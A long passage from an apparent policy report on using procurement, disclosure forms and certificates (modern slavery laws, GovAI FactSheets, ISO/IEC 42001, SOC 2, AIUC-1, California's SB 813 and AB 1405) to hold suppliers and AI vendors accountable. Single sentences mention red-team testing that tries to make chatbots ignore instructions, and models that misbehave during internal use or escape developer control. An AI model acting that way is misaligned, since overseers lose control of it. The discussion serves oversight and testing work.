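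The evidence for this is mostly testimony, which the statements can't confirm. A record of board approval doesn't show whether the directors discussed the subject at length or approved the statement with little discussion. Still, the claim is plausible for companies that had never considered the problem, and it fits Miller's finding that American employers kept the better hiring methods they had developed under a federal rule.

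Supporters also argue that a weak duty prepares the way for a strong one, and the record supports this. In 2026 the governments of Britain, Australia and Canada all proposed tougher rules, and the British and Australian proposals build directly on the reporting laws. But Britain consulted on strengthening section 54 in 2019 and did not introduce the necessary bill until June 2026. In the meantime, having a law that ministers could call world-leading may have made a stronger one seem less urgent.

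### Stopping goods at the border

The United States has gone further, at least for Xinjiang, in western China. The Chinese authorities have placed Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the region, in state labour programmes. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, American customs officers must presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour. To get a shipment released, the importer has to show that it has no link with the region, or produce clear and convincing evidence that nobody was forced to make it. *Forced labour in supply chains*, a summary by the British law firm Foot Anstey, points to this "rebuttable presumption" as a model for Britain.

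The Uyghur Act's presumption of forced labor gives companies a financial reason to trace their materials. Suppose it costs $30,000 to trace the cotton in a $1 million shipment of shirts. Under a reporting law or the conflict minerals rule, a company that doesn't trace the cotton saves $30,000 and can truthfully report that it doesn't know the cotton's origin. Under the Uyghur Act, the same company could lose the use of the whole shipment. No auditor has to prove that anyone was forced to work, which would be almost impossible in a region where workers can't speak freely.

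Figures for detained shipments would show how actively officers enforce the law, but would be a poor measure of its effect on workers. Detentions could fall because importers had cleaned up their supply chains or because they had learned to hide the origin of their goods. Direct imports from Xinjiang could also fall while the same cotton arrived in shirts sewn in another country. And a manufacturer can fully obey the law by using traceable cotton for American orders and Xinjiang cotton for all others, which adds little expense if it already buys both.

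British officials fear that goods made with forced labour are being diverted to Britain. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026) warns that the country is "becoming a dumping ground for forced labour goods". A committee of MPs has used the same phrase. When the committee questioned the Chinese clothing company Shein, Shein's representative repeatedly declined to confirm whether its products contained cotton from China, including Xinjiang. Economic theory would predict this kind of diversion, but the warnings don't measure how much has taken place.

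America's rules have also affected other governments. An American trade investigation concluded that 60 trading partners were failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to Linklaters' *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting*. The investigation found that Canada had suitable rules but did not enforce them effectively. Canada then introduced a bill to replace them with stricter tracing of high-risk goods. The American government also cited Britain's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs, according to UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). British ministers promised a law four months after the MPs' committee raised this in July 2026. The committee credits its own pressure, but the threat to British exports may also have helped. The threat of losing access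 to a large market may therefore spread a rule between countries faster than a decade of published statements did.

### Slavery checks in the English health service

The National Health Service (Procurement, Slavery and Human Trafficking) Regulations, which came into force on 17 May 2026, bind the buyer instead of the seller. Public bodies buying for the health service in England must assess the risk of modern slavery before they invite bids, or before they award the contract if there is no competition. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to deal with the risks they find. The duty to assess risk applies at any contract value, according to *Here's what the UK's new modern slavery NHS procurement law requires*, a summary by the supply-chain software company Sourcemap.

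The scale of the problem explains the rule. NHS England's *Tackling modern slavery in NHS procurement* describes a government review of suppliers that accounted for 60% of spending on medical consumables, such as gloves and gowns. The review rated 21% of the suppliers as high risk and another 16% as medium. These are estimates of risk, not findings of slavery, but they suggest that the health service can't refuse to deal with every doubtful supplier, because hospitals need these products.

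The rule's best feature is its timing. A buyer that considers forced labour before inviting bids can write conditions into the contract, such as a right to inspect the factory or a duty to repay workers' recruitment fees, whereas a section 54 statement comes months after the goods have arrived. The rule's weak point is the phrase "reasonable and proportionate", which a hospital short of time could read as a duty to fill in a form. The regulations are too new for anyone to know how hospitals will interpret the phrase. Researchers could find out by checking whether high-risk suppliers receive different contract terms and whether anybody enforces them.

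### The reforms of 2026

Britain's Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, would turn most of section 54's suggestions into duties. Companies would have to cover set topics, and the person signing the statement would have to declare it accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. Public authorities with budgets above a set threshold would also have to report. Ministers could introduce fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher.

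On several topics, the bill would still let a company state that it had taken no action, provided it gave reasons. BIICL expects the bill to produce more statements but not much better ones. The AIMSCheck figures suggest that this is slightly too pessimistic, since companies cover more of the topics in countries that require them. But covering a topic is easier than investigating a supplier, and fining companies for not reporting gives them no reason to investigate more closely.

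Ministers have since accepted that reporting isn't enough. On 4 November 2026 the business secretary called the British system fragmented and too reliant on voluntary action and reporting (Reynolds 2026, *Responsible Business Conduct*). He promised a law requiring companies with a turnover above £350 million to carry out due diligence, which means identifying, assessing and addressing labour exploitation and other human rights abuses in their supply chains. He gave no date beyond "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

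Under a plan from July 2026, Australia is considering making it a crime for a company with revenue above A$100 million to fail to prevent modern slavery in its international supply chains, unless the company can show that it took reasonable steps. The government would also introduce civil penalties for breaking the existing reporting rules. *Legislative reform to punish companies failing to prevent modern slavery* (So, 2026) quotes the union leader Michele O'Neil, who warns that the offence will achieve less if only the police can enforce it and wants a civil right to bring complaints against companies.

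The British and Australian plans both protect a company that followed a reasonable process. Under Reynolds's plan, a regulator could order goods off the market if it found forced labour and the company had also neglected its due diligence. On that wording, a company that had done its checks properly could keep selling goods made with forced labour. The American law applies to the goods themselves, so an importer can't get a shipment released by showing good intentions.

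A public agency buying AI faces the same choice. A developer can run every test in a contract and still deliver a dangerous model, so the agency needs a separate term that lets it suspend use of such a model however diligent the developer has been. It could still penalize a careful developer less than a careless one.

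## What AI vendors tell public buyers

The cheapest way for an agency to learn how a vendor builds and tests its AI is to send the vendor a form. American cities have been trying this since 2024. When officials in San José asked AI companies about privacy and data use, the companies hesitated to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other governments had run into the same reluctance, and in November 2023 about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

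The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions. Vendors have to explain, for example, how they trained the system and on what data. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment article, co-written by someone who worked for San José, compared these details to the nutrition facts on food.

In practice, a vendor has to submit a FactSheet before it can join the coalition or sell to some of its members. This sets a minimum standard, but a low one, because the vendor attests to its own answers and decides how much to write.

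### Thirty-nine completed forms

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale written by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. An answer with little or no relevant information scored 1, a partial answer 2, and a specific one 3. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a detailed but false answer could have scored 3.

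Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

The answers about performance were worse. No vendor earned the top score, and 21 reported no results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. The paper also gives 22 as the number of vendors with the lowest score for evaluation and testing, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its tables contain sample answers but no counts, so readers can't use them to check either number.

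Even the vendors that gave figures told buyers little. One reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppose that vendor sells a chatbot to a city where a fifth of residents' questions are in Spanish. The chatbot could be right 97% of the time in English and only 62% of the time in Spanish, and still average 90%. None of the vendors had tested its product on a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare one vendor's figure with another's.

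The modern slavery statements suggested that buyers should ask for exactly what they want to know. The FactSheet responses weaken that advice, because more than half of vendors didn't give their current level of performance even though the FactSheet includes a question about it. A direct question may work only if companies face consequences for not answering.

The coalition's review looked mainly at whether vendors had completed the form, and left each government to judge the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues don't say why, but the likely reason is that completeness, like an ISO certificate, is easy to check, and many local governments have no expert who could test a claim about accuracy. The check can't have been strict, because many vendors left the question about their responsible-AI strategy blank or answered it with a broken link.

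### Why vendors wrote marketing copy

The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so a vendor's answers may be the first thing a potential customer reads about its product. One vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. So vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and to help cities work more efficiently. When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain.

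Some officials wanted marketing too. One said she or he didn't care how the program worked, only how it solved the problem.

Vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain what vendors told a government. They were especially protective of their methods, such as how they instruct or adapt a model. That fear is a good reason to withhold methods, but a company can publish its chatbot's error rate without revealing how the chatbot works. A vendor with a low error rate would normally want to advertise it, so buyers have some reason to be suspicious when a vendor gives no figure. A small company, though, may never have run the test.

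Other vendors were integrators that didn't know what data the model had been trained on because its developer hadn't told them. Several people suggested adding standard entries to the form for the most common models. This would save vendors from guessing, but somebody would still have to get the facts from the developer.

### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works better as the start of a dialogue than as a test of quality. For instance, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could then ask who does the reviewing, what they look for and how often they overrule the system. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it.

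This is a sensible way to use a weak document, and it led the researchers to advise the coalition against basing any quality certificate on FactSheets alone. But the evidence for it comes from interviews. The study didn't count how often cities asked follow-up questions, or check whether the replies changed what they bought. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them unusual access but may have made them more favorable in their judgments.

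A dialogue also requires an official who knows about the purchase, understands the answers and can refuse to buy. Many cities lack at least one of these.

### AI that arrives without a tender

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They began with professional contacts, who introduced them to others.

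In a formal tender, a city publishes its needs, vendors send proposals, and a committee scores them before the city negotiates a contract. The interviews suggest that cities skip some or all of these steps for most of the AI they acquire. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gaps, based on accounts from officials who had worked with such checklists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore.

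| How the AI arrives | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee buys it for less than the amount that triggers a tender | A subscription paid for with a city purchasing card | Johnson and colleagues |
| It costs nothing | Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive-policing software | Johnson and colleagues |
| The city joins another government's contract | A "piggyback" purchase, often on the terms already agreed | Johnson and colleagues |
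| A vendor adds AI to software the city already uses | New AI features in office software | Johnson and colleagues |
| It is part of a product that nobody bought as AI | A welfare system that used AI to decide which cases came first | Zick and colleagues |
| The government builds it | Most of the Brazilian government's AI tools | Zick and colleagues |

Inexpensive AI tools can still be risky. One city used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The study covered a single square, so it cost too little to trigger the full procurement process. In another city, a free transcription tool could have passed residents' information to its maker.

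Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities "most often" acquire AI outside formal tenders. That is plausible, but it rests on employees' impressions, and some employees didn't know about AI that their colleagues had already bought. Only a count of the AI in use in each city could show what share tender requirements would have covered.

### Who can refuse

In some of the cities, technology staff had to approve every software purchase. In others their advice was optional, and departments such as the police could buy what they liked.

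When a vendor told one city's technology director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she turned the product down because a city council policy made reviewing such information compulsory. Reviewers elsewhere could not block purchases, which often went ahead after a vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. A city can therefore gain some leverage over vendors by changing its own rules, whatever its budget.

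A city's budget still matters, and most of the stories were about cities with little bargaining power. Vendors refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Some wouldn't let cities switch off new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but others depended too heavily on a product to drop it. Another city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

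The problem was worse because cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a product, so they often discovered its faults after giving up their best chance to bargain. One city bought a gunshot detection system and then had to work out for itself how to measure whether it worked, because the vendor provided neither results nor guidance.

These interviews took place while cities were just starting to write rules for AI. Three of the seven had changed their purchasing practices by then, and more may have done so since.

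### Checklists and the experts they need

Many governments give their purchasing staff a checklist of questions about AI. Zick and colleagues studied two, a Canadian government directive and a set of guidelines from the World Economic Forum. They found few gaps in the questions, but they also found that only an expert could judge the answers. A purchasing officer can tell whether an answer is plausible, but often can't tell whether it is satisfactory.

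The Canadian directive, for example, requires tests for unintended bias in the data. Zick and colleagues describe a system for predicting reoffending that is equally accurate for Black and white people but makes opposite mistakes about them. To use invented numbers, suppose it assesses 1,000 people from each group and is wrong about 200 in each.

| | Black people | White people |
| --- | --- | --- |
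| Wrongly rated high risk | 150 | 50 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A vendor could truthfully report that its system is equally accurate for different groups, and a purchasing officer might well accept that as proof of fairness. An expert would ask how many of each group's errors were false positives and how many were false negatives, because these can differ between groups even when overall accuracy is the same.

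Zick and colleagues also asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways vendors could follow the World Economic Forum's guidelines while defeating their purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor might claim that its model was too complex to explain, when a simpler one would be just as accurate. The exercise did not measure how many vendors use such tricks.

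City employees described the same problem. A privacy specialist asked vendors for a standard statistical measure of how well their models fitted the data, but didn't know whether the results were good. Staff in another city never discussed with the vendor that the chatbot they were buying might make things up.

### California's missing systems

Vendors' interest in selling a product may not fully explain their thin answers, since Californian agencies also under-reported when they had nothing to sell. A 2023 state law requires an annual inventory of the "high-risk" automated systems that agencies use to make or assist important decisions about people, in areas such as education, jobs and criminal justice.

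The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), records replies from 198 of 204 agencies, none of which reported a high-risk system. Yet one of the 198, the prisons department, had for at least a decade used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, as CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* pointed out.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June and lists six systems in use. Three assess prisoners or people on parole, two look for student cheating, and one flags unemployment claims that may be fraudulent.

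According to CalMatters, the technology department attributed the increase to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But the department's own account describes interviews only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so an agency that wrongly answered "none" would not have been interviewed. The interviews could also remove systems from the list, and six agencies withdrew entries. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, such as that of a camera network whose automated features were switched off. Press coverage of the first inventory may have done more to raise the count than the checking did.

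Each agency still decides whether a system is high-risk. Zick and colleagues found the same arrangement elsewhere, and noted that an agency that admits to a high risk takes on more work and scrutiny. A purchasing requirement that covers only high-risk AI will therefore miss any system the buyer fails to label as high-risk. California's 2026 order on certifying AI vendors leaves another gap because it doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

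### Buying together

*Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) draws on Royall's seven years of running technology trials for San Antonio, Texas. Royall's team tested nearly 30 products and used the results to write requirements for the city's larger purchases, but found that the city alone didn't have enough leverage to make vendors meet them.

Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, in which one government runs a tender and others buy under the same contract. Suppose a proper independent test costs a vendor $500,000 and each city's contract brings it $60,000 in profit. It would take nine cities buying together to make the test worthwhile for the vendor.

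Pooled purchasing can spread bad terms as easily as good ones. A city that buys through another government's contract often doesn't renegotiate it, so it gets whatever terms the first buyer accepted. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These figures don't show how strong the provisions were or how many contracts had no such protection. Still, some of the contracts last for a decade or more, so cities that buy together should get the safety terms right before they sign and reserve the right to update them.

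The Federation of American Scientists also wants states to require a fact sheet from vendors before awarding or renewing a contract. This should reduce the number of blank answers, but it won't ensure that the answers are true. A city could go further by writing the vendor's stated error rate into the contract, with a partial refund if the city measures a higher one. This would give vendors a reason to be careful about what they claim.

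Buyers could also tell one another what happened after the sale. The GovAI Coalition's early plan for the vendor registry called for agencies to report which products they had used and to review them. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend something similar. Such reviews would cost little and would come from buyers rather than vendors. However, a city would mostly notice obvious faults and could easily miss bias or a security weakness.

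### Testing together

With shared testing, cities would not each need to find their own expert. In March 2026 the General Services Administration and CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, announced a partnership to help federal agencies assess AI before they deploy it and measure its performance afterwards (NIST, 2026). Cities might be able to use the same methods.

A central test can't replace a local one. Royall found that systems trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on the streets of San Antonio. Central testing suits qualities that don't change from place to place, such as how easily an attacker can make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Before signing a long contract, a city could run a short local trial to see whether the product works with its streets, forms and languages.

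For goods such as water-treatment chemicals, governments rely on independent accredited laboratories. Royall wrote in 2025 that AI had no comparable system. Several of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted someone else to vet products. But an accreditation body needs a standard to hold laboratories to. Zick and colleagues argue that governments and private auditors should first agree on what an AI audit covers, and that someone will have to certify the experts. If vendors chose and paid the laboratories, cities would also face the same conflict of interest that made Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable. For now, agencies often fall back on ISO and other certificates that cover a company's general practices.

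The engineering association IEEE published a standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119, in 2025. Kuehnert and colleagues class it with reforms that rely on structured documents and disclosure. A common procedure could help an inexperienced city ask good questions in the right order and save vendors from filling out a different form for every customer. The standard can't make a vendor answer, and it will have little effect on AI that an employee buys with a purchasing card. It is also too new to have much of a track record.

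### Small vendors and larger buyers

The vendors in the FactSheet study had chosen to join a group that promotes transparency. Companies that didn't join may well disclose less, which would make the study's results too favorable. But some of those that joined were small firms looking for publicity, and established companies might have better test results to show. The study can't show which bias is larger, or whether vendors with poor FactSheets had unsafe products.

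Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor employees, all from companies with 200 people or fewer. The interviews therefore provide evidence of how small companies that build on other firms' models deal with local government, but very little evidence of how frontier model developers would respond to a demand for safety tests.

It is also unclear whether larger buyers get better answers. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Some sought AI through new contracts, and in other cases vendors took the initiative, as they did in the cities. A federal department or a large bank has more money to spend and more experts to read the replies, and it may learn things under a confidentiality agreement that no vendor would put in a public registry. Researchers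 could check by comparing what the same vendor told a small city, a federal agency and a bank about the same product. If only the bank received test results, the cities' problem would be that they have too little bargaining power or that the answers they receive are made public, but if no buyer received any, the vendor might not have test results to share.

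## What AI certificates cover and which private buyers ask for them

An AI vendor that has no test results, or prefers to keep them private, can show the buyer a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. SOC 2 is an older American audit of computer security that many software buyers know. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Buyers learn quite different things from each of these.

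### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 set out its requirements. A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company then assesses the risks of its AI and its effects on people and society, chooses how to deal with them, trains its staff and carries out the plan. It audits itself, has its managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong.

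Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls, in nine groups.

| Subject | Controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy regularly |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools and computers a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Decide how to test a system and what counts as passing |
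| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for users and others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Make sure that people use a system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers' work fits the company's own approach to AI |

None of the controls limits what an AI system may do. Suppose one developer releases a chatbot if it refuses 70% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and another requires 99%. Both could hold a certificate, as long as each had assessed the risk, set its own pass mark, run the test and kept the records.

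A company doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. The Irish certifier NSAI has a draft form for pricing audits, *Request For Quotation Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, on which applicants can tick "fewer controls", "all controls" or "additional controls". Two certificates with the same wording can therefore cover different controls, and a buyer needs the Statement of Applicability to tell them apart.

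The supplier controls matter most to a buyer who deals with an integrator. They require the integrator to have a process for checking that what it buys fits its own approach to AI. An integrator could satisfy them by sending the model's developer a questionnaire and filing the reply, which is much weaker than a flow-down clause requiring a particular test.

### What the auditor doesn't see

NSAI also asks applicants whether they will withhold anything from the audit team, such as source code, raw datasets, security logs or evidence of whether controls work. A company may have good reasons to protect all of these, and a competent certifier should refuse the job if it can't do a proper audit without them. But a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the auditor examined the logs or relied on the company's account of them.

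The scope statement can leave out even more. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate covering four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models from several developers. That certificate concerns how Amazon manages the service, so it gives a customer no evidence that the developer of a rented model tested it for dangerous abilities. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that an accredited certifier had certified its AI management system. This certificate is more relevant to frontier safety because Anthropic trains the models itself, but a buyer would still have to check whether the scope includes research on unreleased models.

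### How the certificates compare on severe risks

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against the AICPA's criteria for security, and the company can choose to have availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing examined too. A Type 1 report covers how the company designed its controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Accountants call this an attestation, but under the definitions given earlier it is a third-party audit. The buyer gets a report that describes the auditor's tests and any failures, which is more useful than a certificate if the buyer reads it.

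AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that links certification to insurance. The standard requires outsiders to test the agent itself, for example by trying to make it produce harmful answers or take actions it shouldn't. They must repeat the tests during the year.

The table compares what the three cover with five practices that are relevant to severe risk. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

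| Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A testing process, but the company chooses the tests and pass marks | Not covered | Tests of the agent, though not of everything the underlying model can do |
| Safeguards against misuse | Depends on the company's own risk assessment | Covers misuse of the company's computers, not of its model | Specific requirements, including on cyberattacks and weapons |
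| Security of model weights | No dedicated control | Access controls, if the audited system includes the weights | Protects the deployed agent; another company often holds the weights |
| Incident reporting | A plan for telling users | Response to security incidents | Plans for responding to several kinds of failure |
| Oversight of internal use | General rules for responsible use | Controls on staff access | Mostly concerns the product on sale |

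AIUC-1 comes closest to testing for harm, but it tests too far down the supply chain to show whether a frontier model is dangerous. A company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model can block questions about nerve agents, but it can't remove the knowledge from the model, and other customers can rent the same model without that filter.

All three are weakest on internal use. A developer may use a new model to write its own code for months before selling the model, and a misbehaving model could do serious damage in that time. ISO/IEC 42001 could cover internal use if the certificate's scope included the developer's research teams. A buyer who cares about this therefore has to specify the scope as well as the standard.

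The newest version of the accountants' scheme is also about a different kind of risk, which is business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced the joint certification in October 2026 and call it the first comprehensive, independent review of this risk. A business that buys an agent wants to know about its own losses, so such a review counts harm to people who never bought the product only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits or lost customers for the business.

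### Why the certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data, records, accuracy and human oversight of each "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The provider has to show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company manages AI in an organised way, but it can't show that a particular hiring tool is accurate enough. The standard also covers risks to the company's own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

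The standard's European name could confuse buyers. NSAI's form refers to "I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026", where "EN" means that the European standards bodies have adopted the standard. Adoption alone has no legal effect under the Act. Following a standard gives a company a presumption that it meets the Act's requirements only if the European Commission has published the standard's reference for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements that the standard covers.

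European committees have been writing separate standards to fill that role. One of them, prEN 18286, covers quality management under the Act and was released in draft for public comment in October 2025. The Act has other rules for general-purpose models, which developers can follow through a code of practice published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the code directly covers security, serious incidents and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so a buyer interested in severe risk would learn more from a developer's record under the code than from its ISO certificate.

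### What private buyers ask for

Much of the publicity about demand for certificates comes from companies that sell help in getting them. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the compliance company Scytale ran billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week. The ads were about a start-up whose prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2, which the start-up didn't have. That surely happens, but Scytale profits if start-ups believe it happens all the time. Many of the percentages quoted for buyers that require ISO/IEC 42001, or for vendors that plan to adopt it, have the same problem and are not good evidence of either.

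Buyers' own terms are better evidence of what they require. Under Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme, suppliers that handle personal or confidential data attest each year that they meet the company's data-protection requirements. In 2024 Microsoft added requirements for AI systems, including adversarial testing and a plan for incidents. Some AI suppliers also need outside assurance, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can count as that assurance.

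Microsoft's programme is a purchasing requirement, so a small software company that wants Microsoft's business has a strong reason to meet it. The programme probably has much less influence on frontier developers, because there are few of them, Microsoft depends on some of them, and they negotiate their own contracts. It can therefore spread certificates among thousands of ordinary suppliers without changing how frontier developers test their models.

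Regulators require banks to look beyond certificates. Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, a bank may use a supplier's certificates and audit reports, but for critical functions it should not rely solely on them over time. The bank has to judge whether the audit covered the systems it uses, and keep the right to carry out its own audits. It may also join other customers in a pooled audit. Since January 2025 an EU law on financial firms' computer systems has required similar rights of access and inspection in contracts for critical services.

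In a pooled audit, the customers choose the auditor and decide what it examines, which avoids two of the weaknesses in ordinary certification. Twenty banks sharing a $1 million audit would each pay $50,000. But the guidelines concern whether a bank can keep operating and protect its data, so banks have had no regulatory reason to use their audit rights to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

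Insurers could also put pressure on vendors by charging careful ones less, but some have chosen to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A vendor that loses this cover can't regain it by testing its model more carefully unless an insurer offers a policy that rewards such testing.

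AIUC offers an insurance policy together with its certificate. The advantage over ordinary certification is that an insurer that has to pay claims loses money if the certificate is too lenient, while an ordinary certifier earns its fee whether or not the product later causes harm. But if a policy pays at most $50 million, an accident that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $50 million, so the insurer has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger accident.

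### The Delve allegations

SOC 2 has a long history and a profession behind it, which makes the accusations against Delve worrying for newer schemes. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In 2026 an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver published a post, *Delve*, containing what it presents as a leaked spreadsheet and audit reports. DeepDelver alleges, among other things, that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

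IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises allegations that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended, and that some controls were marked as effective despite missing evidence on who had access to systems, what the systems logged or whether anyone had tested the incident response. If they are accurate, hundreds of companies may hold SOC 2 reports that don't describe their real security.

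Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying pre-filled evidence, and describes the material as standard templates.

These are anonymous allegations, and a leaked draft can mislead because an auditor might write a report's wording in advance and change it if the tests go badly. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' testing records would help show whether that happened. If the conclusions never changed, even for clients with missing evidence, the innocent explanation would be hard to believe.

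Even if Delve's reply is entirely correct, it points to a weakness in how companies buy audits. A start-up can pay one company for software that collects the evidence and an auditor for an opinion on it. If the auditor relies on the software company for a steady flow of clients, it has a reason to accept the evidence without questioning it. The start-up wants its report quickly, and its customer often wants only to see that a report exists, so none of these parties gains much from a slow and sceptical audit.

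Without waiting for the facts about Delve, a buyer can read the auditor's tests as well as the opinion, ask who prepared the evidence, and check one control itself. For example, it could ask the vendor to show, on a live call, who can currently log in to the servers that hold its model.

### California's verifiers and auditors

California is trying to regulate the people who check AI. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets large developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish those practices. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly rely on outside evaluators for such checks, and that these evaluators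 audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about these evaluators. One of them, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show that they can assess an AI model's risks, and must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports.

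SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Earlier versions gave developers a strong reason to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a version that would have given developers of certified models immunity from civil suits. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe this protection as a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a suit.

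Dropping that protection was probably wise. A developer that could escape liability by passing an audit would have paid well for a lenient one, leaving injured people to bear the losses. But lawmakers also dropped the early version's useful requirement that a certifier plan for named dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that escape their developer's control. The final law has no such list, so one verifier could test for weapons risks while another looked mainly at bias, and the state could designate both.

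The second law, AB 1405, covers people who audit whether AI systems comply with California law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors will have to join a public register. They may not audit systems that they designed or ran, or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version would have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the final one allows them as soon as the audit ends.

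AB 1405 also requires auditors to list anything they couldn't examine and any important gaps in their access. An ISO certificate leaves this information out. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't give customers a right to see it. A buyer could get that right by adding one sentence to its contract with the company.

The law's ban on auditing one's own work wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over Delve, which collects the evidence but says that separate firms give the opinions. A broader rule in the law might help, because it bars any auditor with a business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. But the law applies only to audits of compliance with state law, and a SOC 2 audit for a customer usually isn't one.

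### The deadlines and the November recommendations

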